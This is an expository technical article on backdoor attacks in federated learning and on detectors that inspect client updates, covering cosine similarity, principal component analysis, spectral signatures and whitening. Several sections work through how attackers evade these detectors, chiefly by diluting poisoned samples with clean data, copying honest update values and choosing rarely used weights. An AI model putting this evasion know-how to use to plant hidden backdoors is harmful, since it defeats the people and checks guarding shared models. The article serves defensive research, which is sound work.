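# Detecting backdoors from client updates in federated learning, and how clean training data hides them

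## How federated learning works and how a backdoor enters it

Federated learning trains one machine-learning model on data that stay with the people or organisations who hold them. Each participant, called a client, trains a copy of the shared model on its own data and sends only the resulting model to a central server. The usual example of a client is a phone, which trains on its owner's messages and photographs. Because the server never sees a client's data, it cannot check them, and a malicious client can train on doctored examples. One family of defences tries to identify malicious clients from the numbers they send to the server. Attackers are hardest to identify this way when they train mostly on clean examples.

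### One round of federated averaging

McMahan, Moore and colleagues (2016), in *Communication-Efficient Learning of Deep Networks from Decentralized Data*, introduced the term "federated learning" along with the standard algorithm, federated averaging. For this purpose a neural network is a long list of numbers, its weights. Write $w_t$ for the list at the start of round $t$. The server picks a random fraction of the clients and sends each of them $w_t$. Client $k$ splits its own examples into small batches. For each batch it computes the gradient, the direction in weight space along which the error grows fastest, and moves the weights a small step the opposite way. After one or more passes over its data it returns the changed list, $w_{t+1}^k$. The server then averages what came back, counting each client in proportion to its number of examples:

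$$w_{t+1} = \sum_k \frac{n_k}{n}\, w_{t+1}^k$$

Here $n_k$ is the number of examples that client $k$ holds and $n$ is the total over the clients in the round.

The *client update* is the difference between the model a client returns and the model it received, $\Delta_k = w_{t+1}^k - w_t$. The fractions $n_k/n$ add up to one, so the averaging rule can also take the form that Fung, Yoon and Beschastnikh (2018), in *Mitigating Sybils in Federated Learning Poisoning*, use:

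$$w_{t+1} = w_t + \sum_k \frac{n_k}{n}\, \Delta_k$$

Suppose a model weight is 0.50, and a client with 100 examples returns 0.54 while a client with 300 examples returns 0.48. Their updates are +0.04 and −0.02. The average, weighted by example count, is −0.005, so the new value is 0.495. *Mitigating Backdoors in Federated Learning with FLD* (Lin, Wu and colleagues, 2023) notes that backdoor experiments usually count every client equally instead. In a real system, a client can gain influence over the average by copying its own data to inflate its example count.

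After several local steps, a client's update $\Delta_k$ is a sum of many gradients, each computed at slightly different weights. Many papers call $\Delta_k$ the client's gradient, which is accurate, up to sign and scale, only when the client takes a single step on all its data at once.

### What a backdoor is

The standard example of a backdoor comes from Gu, Dolan-Gavitt and Garg (2017), in *BadNets*. They started with 8,612 images of American traffic signs in three classes: stop, speed limit and warning. They added a yellow square, about the size of a Post-it note, to the bottom of the sign in some training images, and labelled the marked stop signs as speed-limit signs. The network trained on this mixture classified 90.3% of stop signs with the square as speed-limit signs. Its average accuracy on unmarked signs was 89.3%, compared with 90.0% for a network trained on clean data. They also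 photographed a real stop sign near their office with a Post-it stuck on it, and the network classified it as a speed-limit sign with 95% confidence.

The hidden behaviour is the *backdoor* and the yellow square is the *trigger*. Gu and colleagues controlled the whole training set. In federated learning, the doctored images are on the malicious clients' devices, and the backdoor has to survive averaging with the other clients' updates.

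*How To Backdoor Federated Learning* (Bagdasaryan, Veit and colleagues, 2018) describes backdoors with triggers other than stickers. In one, an image classifier labels any car with a racing stripe as a bird. In another, a keyboard model completes certain sentences with a word the attacker chose. The paper also recommends mixing correctly labelled and backdoored inputs in every training batch, so that the model learns to tell them apart. If a client trained only on stickered stop signs labelled "speed limit", nothing in its data would tie the label to the sticker rather than to the stop sign. Backdoor training therefore ordinarily includes some clean data, even when the attacker isn't using it as camouflage.

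Other attacks aim to reduce accuracy. *Dataset Security for Machine Learning* (Goldblum, Tsipras and colleagues, 2020) calls an attack untargeted when it degrades a model's behaviour on a wide range of inputs. Such attacks show up in ordinary testing, and so do some narrower ones. Fung and colleagues trained a digit classifier with ten honest clients, each holding images of one digit, and two malicious clients holding images of 1s labelled as 7s. The final model classified 96.2% of 1s as 7s, and its accuracy on the digit 1 fell from 96.5% to zero. Anyone with a handful of test images would notice. The stop-sign network lost less than one point of average accuracy, so a tester who didn't know about the yellow square would have passed it.

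### What the attacker controls and what the server sees

The threat model throughout is a common one. The attacker controls a minority of the clients, under 50% in the version that Lin and colleagues adopt. On those clients, as Bagdasaryan and colleagues set out, the attacker chooses the training data, the training procedure and settings such as the learning rate, can alter the weights before sending them, and can change tactics from round to round. The attacker has no hold over the honest clients or over the server's averaging. The server is honest. It sees each client's update separately and sees no training data. (Some systems use secure aggregation, a cryptographic method that hides individual updates from the server, and there these detectors have nothing to inspect.)

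An attacker who only poisons the data is much weaker than one who also tampers with the weights. In a word-prediction task with 80,000 participants, Bagdasaryan and colleagues needed 8 malicious participants to reach 50% accuracy on the backdoor when they scaled up the malicious updates, and 400 when they only poisoned the data. An attacker needs to control only the data to hide a backdoor behind clean data, but can combine this with other techniques.

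Fung and colleagues do not assume that malicious clients are a minority. They let the attacker open any number of fake accounts, or sybils, and require only that some honest client holds examples of every class.

Two easily confused fractions describe how much poison there is. The *poisoned data rate*, $\rho$, is the share of a malicious client's training samples that carry the trigger and the attacker's label. The *malicious client fraction*, $\varepsilon$, is the share of the clients in a round that the attacker controls. Suppose 100 clients hold 500 images each and all take part. If 20 of them are malicious and each poisons 10% of its images, then $\varepsilon$ = 20%, $\rho$ = 10%, and 1,000 of the 50,000 images, or 2%, are poisoned. The overall rate is also 2% if two malicious clients poison all their images, but the server then receives two malicious updates computed only from poisoned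 data, rather than twenty computed mostly from clean data.

Random selection makes the number of malicious clients vary between rounds. If the server draws 10 of those 100 clients each round, the average round contains two of the 20 malicious ones. About one round in ten contains none, and about one in forty contains five or more, so a minority of the population can make up half of a round. Experimenters often avoid this variation by fixing the number per round. Lin and colleagues, for example, put between zero and four malicious clients among every ten.

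### Measuring the attack and the detector

The *attack success rate* (ASR) is the share of triggered test inputs on which the finished model does what the attacker wants. *Main-task accuracy* is the share of inputs without the trigger that the model gets right. Nguyen, Nguyen and colleagues (2023) observe in *Backdoor Attacks and Defenses in Federated Learning* that for most attack strategies, success means both are high. A defender wants to lower the ASR without lowering main-task accuracy.

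Two more measures describe the detector. The *true positive rate* is the share of malicious clients that it flags, and the *false positive rate* is the share of honest clients that it flags. If 20 of 100 clients are malicious and a detector flags 18 of them and 8 of the 80 honest clients, its true positive rate is 90% and its false positive rate is 10%. Nguyen and colleagues use "TPR" for a different ratio, the malicious share of all flagged clients, so comparisons with other papers need care. Statisticians call this ratio precision, and in this example it is 18 out of 26, or 69%. A high true positive rate doesn't guarantee a low ASR, because the two malicious updates that the detector missed still enter the average.

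### Clients whose data differ

Honest clients mostly have different data. One person photographs dogs and another photographs food, and no single user's data represent the whole population. Such data are called *non-IID* because they are not independent and identically distributed, as training usually assumes. McMahan and colleagues tested an extreme case in which most of the 100 clients had images of only two digits. With the same network and settings, federated averaging needed about 20 rounds to reach 99% accuracy when the data were shuffled, and more than 200 with the two-digit clients. These differences in data also make honest updates point in different directions, which makes malicious updates harder to detect.

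Experimenters usually set the degree of difference with one number, $\alpha$. Hsu, Qi and Brown (2019), in *Measuring the Effects of Non-Identical Data Distribution for Federated Visual Classification*, split CIFAR-10, a set of small photographs in ten classes, among 100 clients with 500 training images each. They drew each client's mix of classes from a Dirichlet distribution with parameter $\alpha$, a probability distribution over lists of shares that add up to one. With a very large $\alpha$, every client gets the same mix, and as $\alpha$ approaches zero, each client gets a single class. Lin and colleagues ran their detector at values from 0.1, where clients differ greatly, to 100, which is close to IID.

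Papers scale $\alpha$ differently. Hsu and colleagues multiply $\alpha$ by class shares that sum to one, so with ten classes each class gets the parameter $\alpha/10$. *Rethinking LoRA for Data Heterogeneous Federated Learning* (2026), which describes $\alpha$ = 0.5 as severe heterogeneity, gives each class the full $\alpha$, so with ten classes its 0.5 corresponds to 5 on the scale of Hsu and colleagues. A given class then makes up 10% of a client's data on average, with a standard deviation of 12 percentage points. At 0.5 on the scale of Hsu and colleagues, the standard deviation is 24 points, so clients differ much more from one another.

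### Two ways to compare updates

In a model with only two weights, each update can be drawn as an arrow on a sheet of paper, with the change in one weight shown horizontally and the change in the other vertically. For example, eight honest clients might send arrows close to (1, 0), which point right, while two malicious clients send (1, 2), which points steeply up and to the right.

*Cosine similarity* measures the angle between two arrows and ignores their lengths:

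$$\cos(u, v) = \frac{u \cdot v}{\|u\|\,\|v\|}$$

Cosine similarity is 1 for arrows in the same direction, 0 for arrows at a right angle and −1 for arrows in opposite directions. The two malicious arrows have a cosine similarity of 1 with each other and about 0.45 with an honest arrow, which is an angle of about 63 degrees. Fung and colleagues prefer this measure to plain distance because an attacker can stretch or shrink an update freely, but turning it away from the attack's goal weakens the attack. The length of an honest update also depends on things the server doesn't set, such as the client's learning rate.

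*Principal component analysis* (PCA) uses all the updates together. It treats the tips of the ten arrows as points and subtracts their average to centre them on zero. The first principal component is the direction along which the points spread out most. The second is the direction of greatest spread at a right angle to the first, and so on. In this picture the first component runs up and down the page. The honest clients sit near −0.4 along it and the malicious ones at 1.6, so one number per client is enough to separate them. PCA is useful because real updates are very large. Even the small digit-recognition network that McMahan and colleagues trained has 1,663,370 weights, and PCA can reduce each update to one or two coordinates.

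If the honest clients' data is non-IID, four of them might send (−2, 0) and the other four (4, 0), while the two malicious clients still send (1, 2). PCA finds the directions in which the updates differ most, whatever the cause, so the first component is now horizontal. The malicious updates score exactly zero on it, midway between the two honest groups. They would still stand out on the second component, if the server kept it.

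### Outliers, or too much alike

Designers of detectors have made two opposite assumptions about poisoned updates. One is that they are outliers, because malicious clients train towards a goal that no other clients have. *ProtegoFed* (2026) lists Krum and Bulyan, two early replacements for plain averaging, among the rules that remove outliers or give them less weight. Fung and colleagues describe a variant of Krum, called Multi-Krum, in which the server discards a preset number of updates furthest from the average. In theory, Multi-Krum can withstand at most 33% malicious clients.

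The other guess is that poisoned updates resemble each other more than honest updates do, because malicious clients share one goal while honest clients hold different data. Fung and colleagues based their defence, FoolsGold, on this idea. It lowers the learning rate of clients whose updates repeatedly point in the same direction. *Defending Against Backdoor Attacks via Alignment Checking in Model-Contrastive Federated Learning* (2026) cites earlier work that observed higher pairwise similarity among malicious updates than among benign ones.

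Both guesses can be true at once, when the malicious updates form a tight clump some distance from the rest. Often, though, one guess suits the client data better than the other. When honest clients hold similar data, as in the picture with eight arrows near (1, 0), an outlier rule works well, but a similarity rule is liable to penalize the honest majority because their updates are alike. When honest updates scatter in all directions, the two matching arrows are suspicious and hardly anything counts as an outlier. A similarity rule can't catch a lone attacker, because there is no other malicious update to match. Under either guess, the poisoned samples have to move the client's update far enough for the server to detect it, which depends on $\rho$.

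## What mixing in clean data does to a poisoned update

When a client takes a single training step, the difference between a poisoned update and an honest one is exactly proportional to ρ, the fraction of the client's samples that are poisoned. Principal component analysis works with squared differences, so an attacker who poisons a tenth as many samples produces a hundredth of the variance.

### The mixture formula

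A client trains to reduce its loss, which is its average error over its samples, and the gradient of an average is the average of the gradients. Take a malicious client with 500 images, 50 of which carry the trigger. Write $c$ for the average gradient over the 450 clean images and $b$ for the average over the 50 poisoned ones. The gradient over all 500 is $0.9c + 0.1b$, and for any poisoned data rate it is

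$$g = (1-\rho)\,c + \rho\,b$$

*RFLBAT* (Wang, Zhai and colleagues, 2022), a paper on a detector that uses PCA, expresses a malicious client's gradient as an average of this kind, with half of every training batch poisoned (ρ = 0.5).

In a single step every client moves its weights by the same multiple of its gradient, so comparing updates amounts to comparing gradients. An honest client with the same kind of data sends $c$. The malicious client differs from it by

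$$(1-\rho)\,c + \rho\,b - c = \rho\,(b - c)$$

Lin and colleagues note that attackers often limit the poisoned data rate to keep the poisoned model close to the benign ones. Attackers can do this just by adding clean samples, without tampering with any weights.

### The angle to an honest update

Suppose that $b$ and $c$ both have length 1 and stand at a right angle. The cosine similarity between the malicious update and an honest one is then

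$$\cos(g, c) = \frac{1-\rho}{\sqrt{(1-\rho)^2 + \rho^2}}$$

The table gives its value at four poisoned data rates, along with the variance the attack adds when 20% of the clients are malicious. All the numbers are illustrative and follow from the assumed lengths and angle, not from any experiment.

| Poisoned data rate ρ | Cosine with an honest update | Angle | Variance added by the attack (ε = 20%) |
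|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 0 | 90° | 0.32 |
| 0.5 | 0.71 | 45° | 0.08 |
| 0.2 | 0.97 | 14° | 0.0128 |
| 0.1 | 0.994 | 6° | 0.0032 |

When ρ is small, the angle shrinks in proportion to ρ, but the gap between its cosine and 1 shrinks faster, roughly as ρ²/2. At ρ = 0.1 the gap is only 0.006, so a detector can use it only if honest updates agree with each other more closely than that.

A rule that looks for updates that are too similar has the same difficulty. It works best when the honest clients' gradients are all orthogonal to each other. Two malicious clients then have different clean gradients and share only $b$. If all these vectors have length 1 and $b$ is orthogonal to the rest, the cosine similarity between the two malicious updates is $\rho^2/((1-\rho)^2+\rho^2)$, which is 1 when all their data are poisoned, 0.5 at ρ = 0.5, 0.06 at ρ = 0.2 and 0.01 at ρ = 0.1.

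### The variance that the attack adds

The last column of the table comes from a short calculation. Let a fraction ε of the clients send $c + \rho(b-c)$ and the rest send $c$. The average update is $c + \varepsilon\rho(b-c)$. Each honest client lies at a distance of $\varepsilon\rho\|b-c\|$ on one side of this average, and each malicious client at $(1-\varepsilon)\rho\|b-c\|$ on the other. Squaring the distances and weighting them by the size of each group gives the variance along the line between the two groups:

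$$(1-\varepsilon)\,\varepsilon^2\rho^2\|b-c\|^2 + \varepsilon\,(1-\varepsilon)^2\rho^2\|b-c\|^2 = \varepsilon(1-\varepsilon)\,\rho^2\,\|b-c\|^2$$

For two vectors of length 1 at a right angle, $\|b-c\|^2$ is 2, so with ε = 20% the attack adds 0.32ρ².

Honest clients also differ from one another. Suppose their updates have a variance of 0.02 along the direction in which they vary most, that this direction has nothing to do with the backdoor, and that they hardly vary along the attack's own direction. The attack produces the first principal component as long as 0.32ρ² exceeds 0.02, which means ρ above 0.25. Below that, the first component describes ordinary differences between honest clients. A server that keeps several components may still have the attack among them, until enough honest directions outrank it. (The real threshold also depends on how well the server can estimate these directions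 from a limited number of updates, which is the subject of theorems on spectral filtering.)

Experiments have used poisoning rates on both sides of this illustrative threshold. The malicious clients in RFLBAT's threat model poison half of each batch. In the trigger-based attacks in *FedGrad* (2023), which also describes a detector, the rate ranges from 5 samples in 64 (about 8%) to 6 in 25 (24%). With the number of malicious clients, $b$ and $c$ held fixed, lowering the rate from 50% to 5 in 64 divides the attack's variance by 41.

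Dilution also weakens the attacker's effect on the shared model. The average update shifts by $\varepsilon\rho(b-c)$, so a tenfold cut in ρ also cuts the push towards the backdoor tenfold. But the variance falls a hundredfold, and an attacker with enough clients can recover the lost push by using more of them. In the earlier example, with 100 clients and 2% of all images poisoned, the average shifts by $0.02(b-c)$ whether two clients poison all their images or twenty poison 10% of theirs. The two clients add a variance of 0.039, and the twenty add 0.0032, about a twelfth as much.

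### Why non-IID data raise the threshold

The 0.02 for honest clients was an assumption, and non-IID data make the true figure larger. An honest client's gradient is an average of the gradients for each class of image, weighted by how common the class is in the client's data, so gradients differ more when clients have more different mixes of classes. *A Client-level Assessment of Collaborative Backdoor Poisoning in Non-IID Federated Learning* (2025) describes this as growing angles between pairs of benign clients, and argues that this spread also makes the malicious updates more effective. The attacker can also widen the angles between malicious updates by using more diverse data on the compromised clients, which makes any rule that looks for matching updates less effective.

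An idealised case shows how strong the effect can be. Suppose the gradients of ten equally common classes, together with $b$, all have length 1 and are at right angles to each other. If the class mixes follow a Dirichlet distribution with $\alpha$ scaled as in Hsu and colleagues, the honest variance is $0.1/(1+\alpha)$ along each of nine directions. The average clean gradient has a squared length of 0.1, so $\|b-c\|^2$ is 1.1 and an attacker with 20% of the clients adds 0.176ρ².

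At α = 100, where the clients' data are almost alike, the honest variance is about 0.001, and the attack's variance exceeds it once ρ passes 7.5%. At α = 0.5, the honest variance is 0.067, and ρ has to pass 62% before the attack's variance exceeds it. Keeping a second or third component would not help the server much at α = 0.5, because an attack below that threshold ranks behind all nine honest directions.

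Clients' updates also differ because each client has a limited number of samples. Even when every client draws from the same distribution, the average gradient over 50 images is noisier than the average over 5,000. This noise adds to the variance among honest updates in every direction, including the direction of the attack.

### The angle and length of the poisoned gradient

In the worked examples, $b$ and $c$ are at a right angle. In *Exploring the Orthogonality and Linearity of Backdoor Attacks*, Zhang, Cheng and colleagues measured the actual angle for a range of attacks on an image classifier trained on CIFAR-10. They took the angle between the average gradient over 1,024 clean images and the average gradient over 1,024 backdoored ones. For the sticker-like trigger of Gu and colleagues, it was 72° after 10 passes over the data and 79° after 100. They treat about 70° as orthogonal in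 practice, given the complexity of deep networks.

Other attacks produced much smaller angles. A composite attack, whose trigger combines ordinary image features, gave 40° and then 43°, close to the 42° that the same procedure gave for a network with no backdoor. When the attacker trained an ordinary patch trigger to work on images of only one class, the angle fell to about 50°.

A smaller angle between $b$ and $c$ helps the attacker because it shrinks $\|b-c\|^2$. When both vectors have length 1, $\|b-c\|^2$ is 2 at a right angle, 1.61 at 79° (the sticker) and 0.54 at 43° (the composite trigger). If 20% of the clients are malicious and the honest variance is 0.02, the attack is no longer the largest source of variance once ρ falls below 0.28 for the sticker or 0.48 for the composite trigger.

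One of their results supports the formula's use of a fixed $b$. When they poisoned 1%, 10% and 50% of the training set with the patch trigger, the angle stayed between 78° and 80°. Adding more clean data seems to change how much of $b$ enters the mixture, but not the direction of $b$. But they trained a single network on pooled data, so the result applies to federated clients only by analogy.

The other assumption, that $b$ and $c$ are equally long, is often wrong. *Anomaly Localization in Model Gradients Under Backdoor Attacks Against Federated Learning* (Bilgin, 2021) uses the last layer of a network to explain why. In that layer, the gradient for a bias weight, a constant added to an output, depends only on the error in that output and the slope of the output function. Mislabelled samples cause large errors, so they tend to produce large gradients. If $b$ is $k$ times as long as $c$ and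 at a right angle to it, the tangent of the angle between the malicious and the honest update is $k\rho/(1-\rho)$. With $\rho = 0.1$, the update turns by 48° if $b$ is ten times as long as $c$, compared with 6° if they are equally long.

An attacker can even choose the length of $b$. *Provable one-poison backdoor attacks on linear models and ReLU neural networks* (2025) constructs attacks that use a single poisoned sample, made strong enough to steer the gradient. The poisoned data rate is then tiny, but $\rho b$ need not be. Dilution therefore hides an update only if the attacker doesn't strengthen the poisoned samples to compensate.

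### More than one local step

Clients usually take many training steps before they send an update, so the mixture formula no longer describes the whole update. The exact counterpart of $\rho(b-c)$ is then the weights after training with the backdoor minus the weights after training without it, a difference that *Backdoor Vectors* (2025) calls a backdoor vector. This vector is not necessarily proportional to $\rho$.

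In a toy model, let $x$ measure how far a client has moved from no backdoor ($x = 0$) to a complete one ($x = 1$). Suppose clean samples have no influence on $x$, and each step on purely poisoned data covers a tenth of the remaining distance. At ρ = 0.1, each step covers a hundredth. After one step, the purely poisoned client is at 0.1 and the diluted client is at 0.01, as the formula predicts. After 100 steps, they are at 1.00 and 0.63. The diluted client has learned most of the backdoor, and a tenfold reduction in poison has lowered $x$ by only about a third.

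The outcome is different if clean samples counteract the backdoor. If they pull $x$ back towards zero with the same strength per sample as the poisoned ones pull it forward, the client settles at $x = \rho$ however long it trains, so $x$ is again proportional to $\rho$. Whether clean samples counteract the backdoor depends on the trigger. They have little effect on a backdoor triggered by a yellow square that never appears in ordinary data.

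*A Knowledge Distillation-Based Backdoor Attack in Federated Learning* (2022) likewise argues that the difference between poisoned and benign updates grows during training. In a simulated round on CIFAR-10 with 4 malicious and 96 benign clients, the malicious updates were far from the rest in both cosine and ordinary distance. Attackers also often train for longer than honest clients. In *FedGrad*'s CIFAR-10 experiments, malicious clients made ten passes over their data in each round and honest clients made two. The extra training would weaken the protection that attackers get from mixing in clean data.

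### What happens as training converges

As the shared model learns its task, its errors on clean data shrink, and $c$ shrinks with them. Lin and colleagues use the approximation that near convergence a client returns almost the same model it received. The poisoned gradient $b$ stays long until the shared model learns the backdoor, which it may not do if, for instance, the server keeps filtering out most of the malicious updates. Suppose $c$ falls to a tenth of its original length while $b$ stays the same length. At ρ = 0.1, the angle between a malicious update and an honest one then grows from 6° to 48°. By this reasoning, dilution gives an attacker less protection late in training.

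Bilgin's experiments complicate the prediction. He trained a small network on CIFAR-10 with ten clients, one of which labelled cars with a stripe as birds, and recorded the largest change in the final layer's bias weights in each round. When a third of the malicious client's data was poisoned, it stood out at first but was indistinguishable from the honest clients after about the seventh round. When a tenth was poisoned, it blended in by about the sixth round. When all of it was poisoned, the client stood out in every round. In the one-third case, the shared model had not learned the backdoor well, so a shrinking $b$ does not obviously explain why the client blended in.

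Bilgin attributes the fading partly to averaging in the client's clean samples, whose gradients keep shrinking and lower the mean. But the honest clients' gradients shrink too, and under the formula a gap of $\rho(b-c)$ should persist if $b$ does. Perhaps raising the output for "bird" on every input is the quickest way to fit the mislabelled cars at first, and the client later fits them through weights elsewhere in the network. The result covers only ten bias weights and a single attacker, so it is weak evidence about whole updates.

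If the backdoor gets into the shared model, $b$ shrinks, and this may happen early. In the centralised experiments of Zhang and colleagues, the patch backdoor worked on every triggered input after 10 passes over the data, when accuracy on clean images was only 71%, before rising to 94%. A malicious client that only maintains a working backdoor has little left to correct, so its updates look honest at almost any ρ. Bilgin similarly concludes from his own results that a server has to catch the anomaly while the attacker is still inserting the backdoor.

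### Flat loss landscapes

Wang, Koyejo and colleagues (2024), in *Invariant Aggregator for Defending against Federated Backdoor Attacks*, also start from the premise that honest gradients are small, but reach the opposite conclusion. They call a region of the loss landscape (the loss as a function of the weights) flat along certain directions if the gradient along those directions stays below some small bound γ, so that moving the weights that way hardly affects performance on clean data. Well-designed networks tend to have such regions around their minima.

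Flatness helps an attacker first because small honest gradients are easy to outweigh. To be sure of controlling a weight for which every honest gradient is below γ, one malicious client among 20 equal ones needs a gradient of 19γ. If γ is 0.001 and updates have a length of about 1, changing one weight by the required 0.019 leaves the cosine with an honest update above 0.999. A backdoor that needs only a few weights can therefore succeed while hardly changing the overall update. *Neurotoxin* (2022) builds a related attack on the observation that most of the length of the combined honest gradient lies in very few weights. Its attacker changes only the others.

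The second advantage is that a malicious client can copy an honest client's values along most directions without weakening the attack much, because the backdoor loss is also flat along them. Wang, Koyejo and colleagues tried this on one malicious and one honest gradient, each with about 11.7 million entries. Only 747 of the malicious entries exceeded 0.01 in size. They kept the 1,000 largest malicious entries and replaced the rest with the honest client's values. The cosine similarity between the two gradients rose to 0.983, and the attack's progress, measured by the loss on backdoored inputs, slowed by 3.85%.

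In the right-angle example, reaching a cosine of 0.983 by dilution alone means lowering the poisoned data rate to about 16%, which leaves 16% of the push along $b$. Copying entries keeps far more of the push at the same cosine, at least for this one pair of gradients, but the attacker must edit the update itself and be able to estimate what honest clients will send.

### A defence that ignores size

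The invariant aggregator that Wang, Koyejo and colleagues propose examines each weight separately, without trying to identify malicious clients. It counts how many clients' updates would raise the weight and how many would lower it. If the difference, as a share of all clients, is below a threshold, the server leaves that weight unchanged. Suppose four malicious clients in a round of 20 push a weight up, while seven honest clients push it up and nine push it down. The count is 11 to 9, a difference of 10%, so at the 20% threshold used for CIFAR-10 the weight stays unchanged. For the weights that pass, the server drops the largest and smallest quarter of the values and averages the rest, so that a few extreme values can't determine the result.

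The first step counts signs, so the size of a disputed push doesn't matter. Diluting the poison should therefore help an attacker little against this step, because a malicious client's sign follows $b$ wherever $\rho b$ outweighs $(1-\rho)c$. In a flat direction, $c$ is close to zero.

An edge-case attack uses backdoored inputs of a kind that honest clients rarely hold. When 20% of clients mounted this attack on CIFAR-10, the ASR was 71.7% under plain averaging, 92.3% under Multi-Krum, 82.1% under a version of Multi-Krum based on cosine similarity, and 0.1% under the invariant aggregator. The invariant aggregator kept main-task accuracy close to that of plain averaging (67.7% against 67.9%). It helped less in classifying the sentiment of Twitter posts, where the ASR fell from 44.0% to 29.6% and accuracy from 72.2% to 68.7%.

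These results fit the flat-landscape argument but don't isolate flatness as the cause. The clients' data were non-IID, which scatters honest updates, and that scatter would also hide an attack from a detector that compares whole vectors. Flatness can weaken the aggregator too. Where the true gradient is tiny, sampling noise can flip the sign of an honest client's update, and according to the paper, enough such flips let a malicious change through.

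### Which effect should dominate

The two arguments differ in what they assume about the attacker. In the convergence argument, $\rho b$ stays fixed while the honest updates shrink. In the flat-landscape argument, the attacker also reduces its push to the little it now needs, or disguises it. An attacker who only poisons data and keeps $\rho$ constant should therefore become easier to spot late in training, provided the shared model hasn't yet learned the backdoor. An attacker who lowers $\rho$ as the honest gradients shrink, or copies honest values, can avoid this.

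The honest clients' data matter at least as much. In the earlier example, where $c$ falls to a tenth of its length, ρ = 0.1 and 20% of the clients are malicious, the attack adds a variance of 0.0016. If the clients have similar data and large samples, the differences between their gradients shrink along with the gradients themselves. A tenfold reduction in these differences lowers the honest variance from 0.02 to 0.0002, making the attack's variance eight times as large as the honest variance. With non-IID data, convergence means only that the clients' gradients cancel on average. Different weights would minimize each client's loss, so its own gradient does not vanish. If the honest variance stays at 0.02, the attack's variance remains about twelve times too small to produce the first component, however long training continues.

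## When principal components can provably find poisoned clients

An attack can produce the first principal component and still go undetected, because the server must also pick out the malicious clients along that component from a limited number of noisy updates. Researchers have proved conditions under which this filtering succeeds. The first proofs were for centralised training, where the defender holds all the data and looks for poisoned samples rather than malicious clients.

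### Spectral signatures

Tran, Li and Mądry (2018), in *Spectral Signatures in Backdoor Attacks*, train a network on the suspect data. They describe each image by its *representation*, the list of numbers it produces in one of the network's later layers. For each label, they subtract the mean representation from each image's representation and find the first principal component $v$. Each image's score is the square of its coordinate along $v$. They then remove the highest-scoring images, 1.5 times as many as the largest number of poisoned images they expect, and train a new network on the rest.

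The trigger alone is enough to predict the label of a poisoned image, so training tends to amplify its signal in the later layers. The same method failed on raw pixels because the signal was too weak.

Their main lemma says how strong the signal has to be. Write $\Delta$ for the difference between the mean representations of the poisoned and the clean images, and ε for the poisoned share. Suppose neither group has a variance above σ² in any direction. If

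$$\|\Delta\|^2 \ge \frac{6\sigma^2}{\varepsilon}$$

then some cut-off on the distance from the overall mean along $v$ separates the groups, with an error rate below ε in each.

The proof starts from the covariance matrix of the mixture, which records its variance in every direction:

$$\Sigma = (1-\varepsilon)\Sigma_c + \varepsilon\Sigma_p + \varepsilon(1-\varepsilon)\,\Delta\Delta^\top$$

Here $\Sigma_c$ and $\Sigma_p$ are the covariances of the clean and poisoned groups. The last term is the variance that the attack adds, the same $\varepsilon(1-\varepsilon)\|\Delta\|^2$ as for client updates, and it lies entirely along $\Delta$. Since $v$ is the direction of greatest variance, the variance along it is at least $\varepsilon(1-\varepsilon)\|\Delta\|^2$. The spread within the groups accounts for at most $\sigma^2$ of this, so the rest must come from the overlap between $v$ and $\Delta$. The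 proof then applies Chebyshev's inequality, by which at most a fraction $\varepsilon$ of the points in any distribution with variance at most $\sigma^2$ lie more than $\sigma/\sqrt{\varepsilon}$ from the mean. This distance grows as $\varepsilon$ shrinks, so rarer poison requires a larger gap.

Tran and colleagues call their constants somewhat arbitrary, and the constant 6 is too small for their proof when the poisoned fraction ε is large. The overall mean moves towards the poisoned group as ε grows, and the printed proof leaves out this shift. With the shift included, 6 is still large enough up to about 5% poison, but at 20% the proof needs a constant of about 12.

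In their experiments on CIFAR-10, each label had 5,000 clean images and the attacker added 250 or 500 poisoned ones. The filter left at most ten poisoned images in 14 of the 16 main runs. The other two runs, which left 57 and 24, both started with 250. In another experiment, they merged cats and dogs into one "pets" label, which makes the clean images more varied, much as non-IID data make honest clients' updates more varied. The filter still removed every poisoned car labelled as a pet.

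Attacks with a smaller gap can evade the filter. *Hidden Trigger Backdoor Attacks* (2019) tested it on an attack whose poisoned training images don't show the trigger. With 100 poisoned images among 800, the filter flagged 135 images, but for most pairs of classes it caught none of the poisoned ones. Attacks can also succeed with little poisoned data. *Optimizing Spectral Signature in Code Backdoor Detection* (2025), a study of models trained on program code, reports a 100% ASR with only 1% of the data poisoned. At that share, the lemma requires the length of $\Delta$ to be more than 24 times σ.

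### Whitening the data

*SPECTRE* (Hayase, Kong and colleagues, 2021) found that plain PCA often fails as the number of poisoned samples falls. In tests on CIFAR-10 with a single coloured pixel as the trigger, filtering and retraining cut the attack success rate from 94.2% to 0.4% with 500 poisoned images, but only from 89.0% to 88.0% with 250. With 125, the rate rose from 62.7% to 83.4% because the filter removed clean images instead of poisoned ones.

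They attribute such failures to directions in which clean data vary little. PCA favours directions with a large total variance, so it can miss a poisoned group that is well separated from the clean data along such a direction. In the earlier picture, with honest updates at (−2, 0) and (4, 0) and malicious ones at (1, 2), the honest updates have a horizontal standard deviation of 3. Suppose they also have a vertical standard deviation of 0.2. If the server measures each coordinate in honest standard deviations from the honest mean, the honest updates are about one unit from the centre and the malicious ones are ten units above it.

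This rescaling is called *whitening*. It maps a point $h$ to $\tilde h = \Sigma_c^{-1/2}(h-\mu_c)$, where $\mu_c$ is the clean mean, so that the clean data have a variance of 1 in every direction. The defender doesn't know which points are clean, so SPECTRE estimates $\mu_c$ and $\Sigma_c$ with a robust method developed by Diakonikolas and colleagues. Roughly, the method finds directions in which the data are too spread out to be Gaussian, and removes the points responsible or gives them less weight.

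SPECTRE first projects the data onto $k$ principal components, because robust estimation in $d$ dimensions needs on the order of $d^2/\varepsilon^2$ samples. The representations had 4,096 dimensions and each label had only about 5,000 images. After whitening, SPECTRE computes a score for each point, called the quantum entropy (QUE) score:

$$\tau = \frac{\tilde h^\top Q_\beta \tilde h}{\mathrm{Tr}(Q_\beta)}, \qquad Q_\beta = \exp\!\left(\frac{\beta(\tilde\Sigma - I)}{\|\tilde\Sigma\|-1}\right)$$

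$\tilde\Sigma$ is the covariance of all the whitened data, clean and poisoned together, and $\|\tilde\Sigma\|$ is its largest variance in any direction. β sets how heavily the score weights directions with excess variance. At β = 0 the score is the squared length of $\tilde h$ divided by $k$, and as β grows the score approaches the squared projection onto the first component. Hayase and colleagues used β = 4. Against one attack with 500 poisoned images, this missed none, while scoring by length missed 3 and scoring by the first component missed 118.

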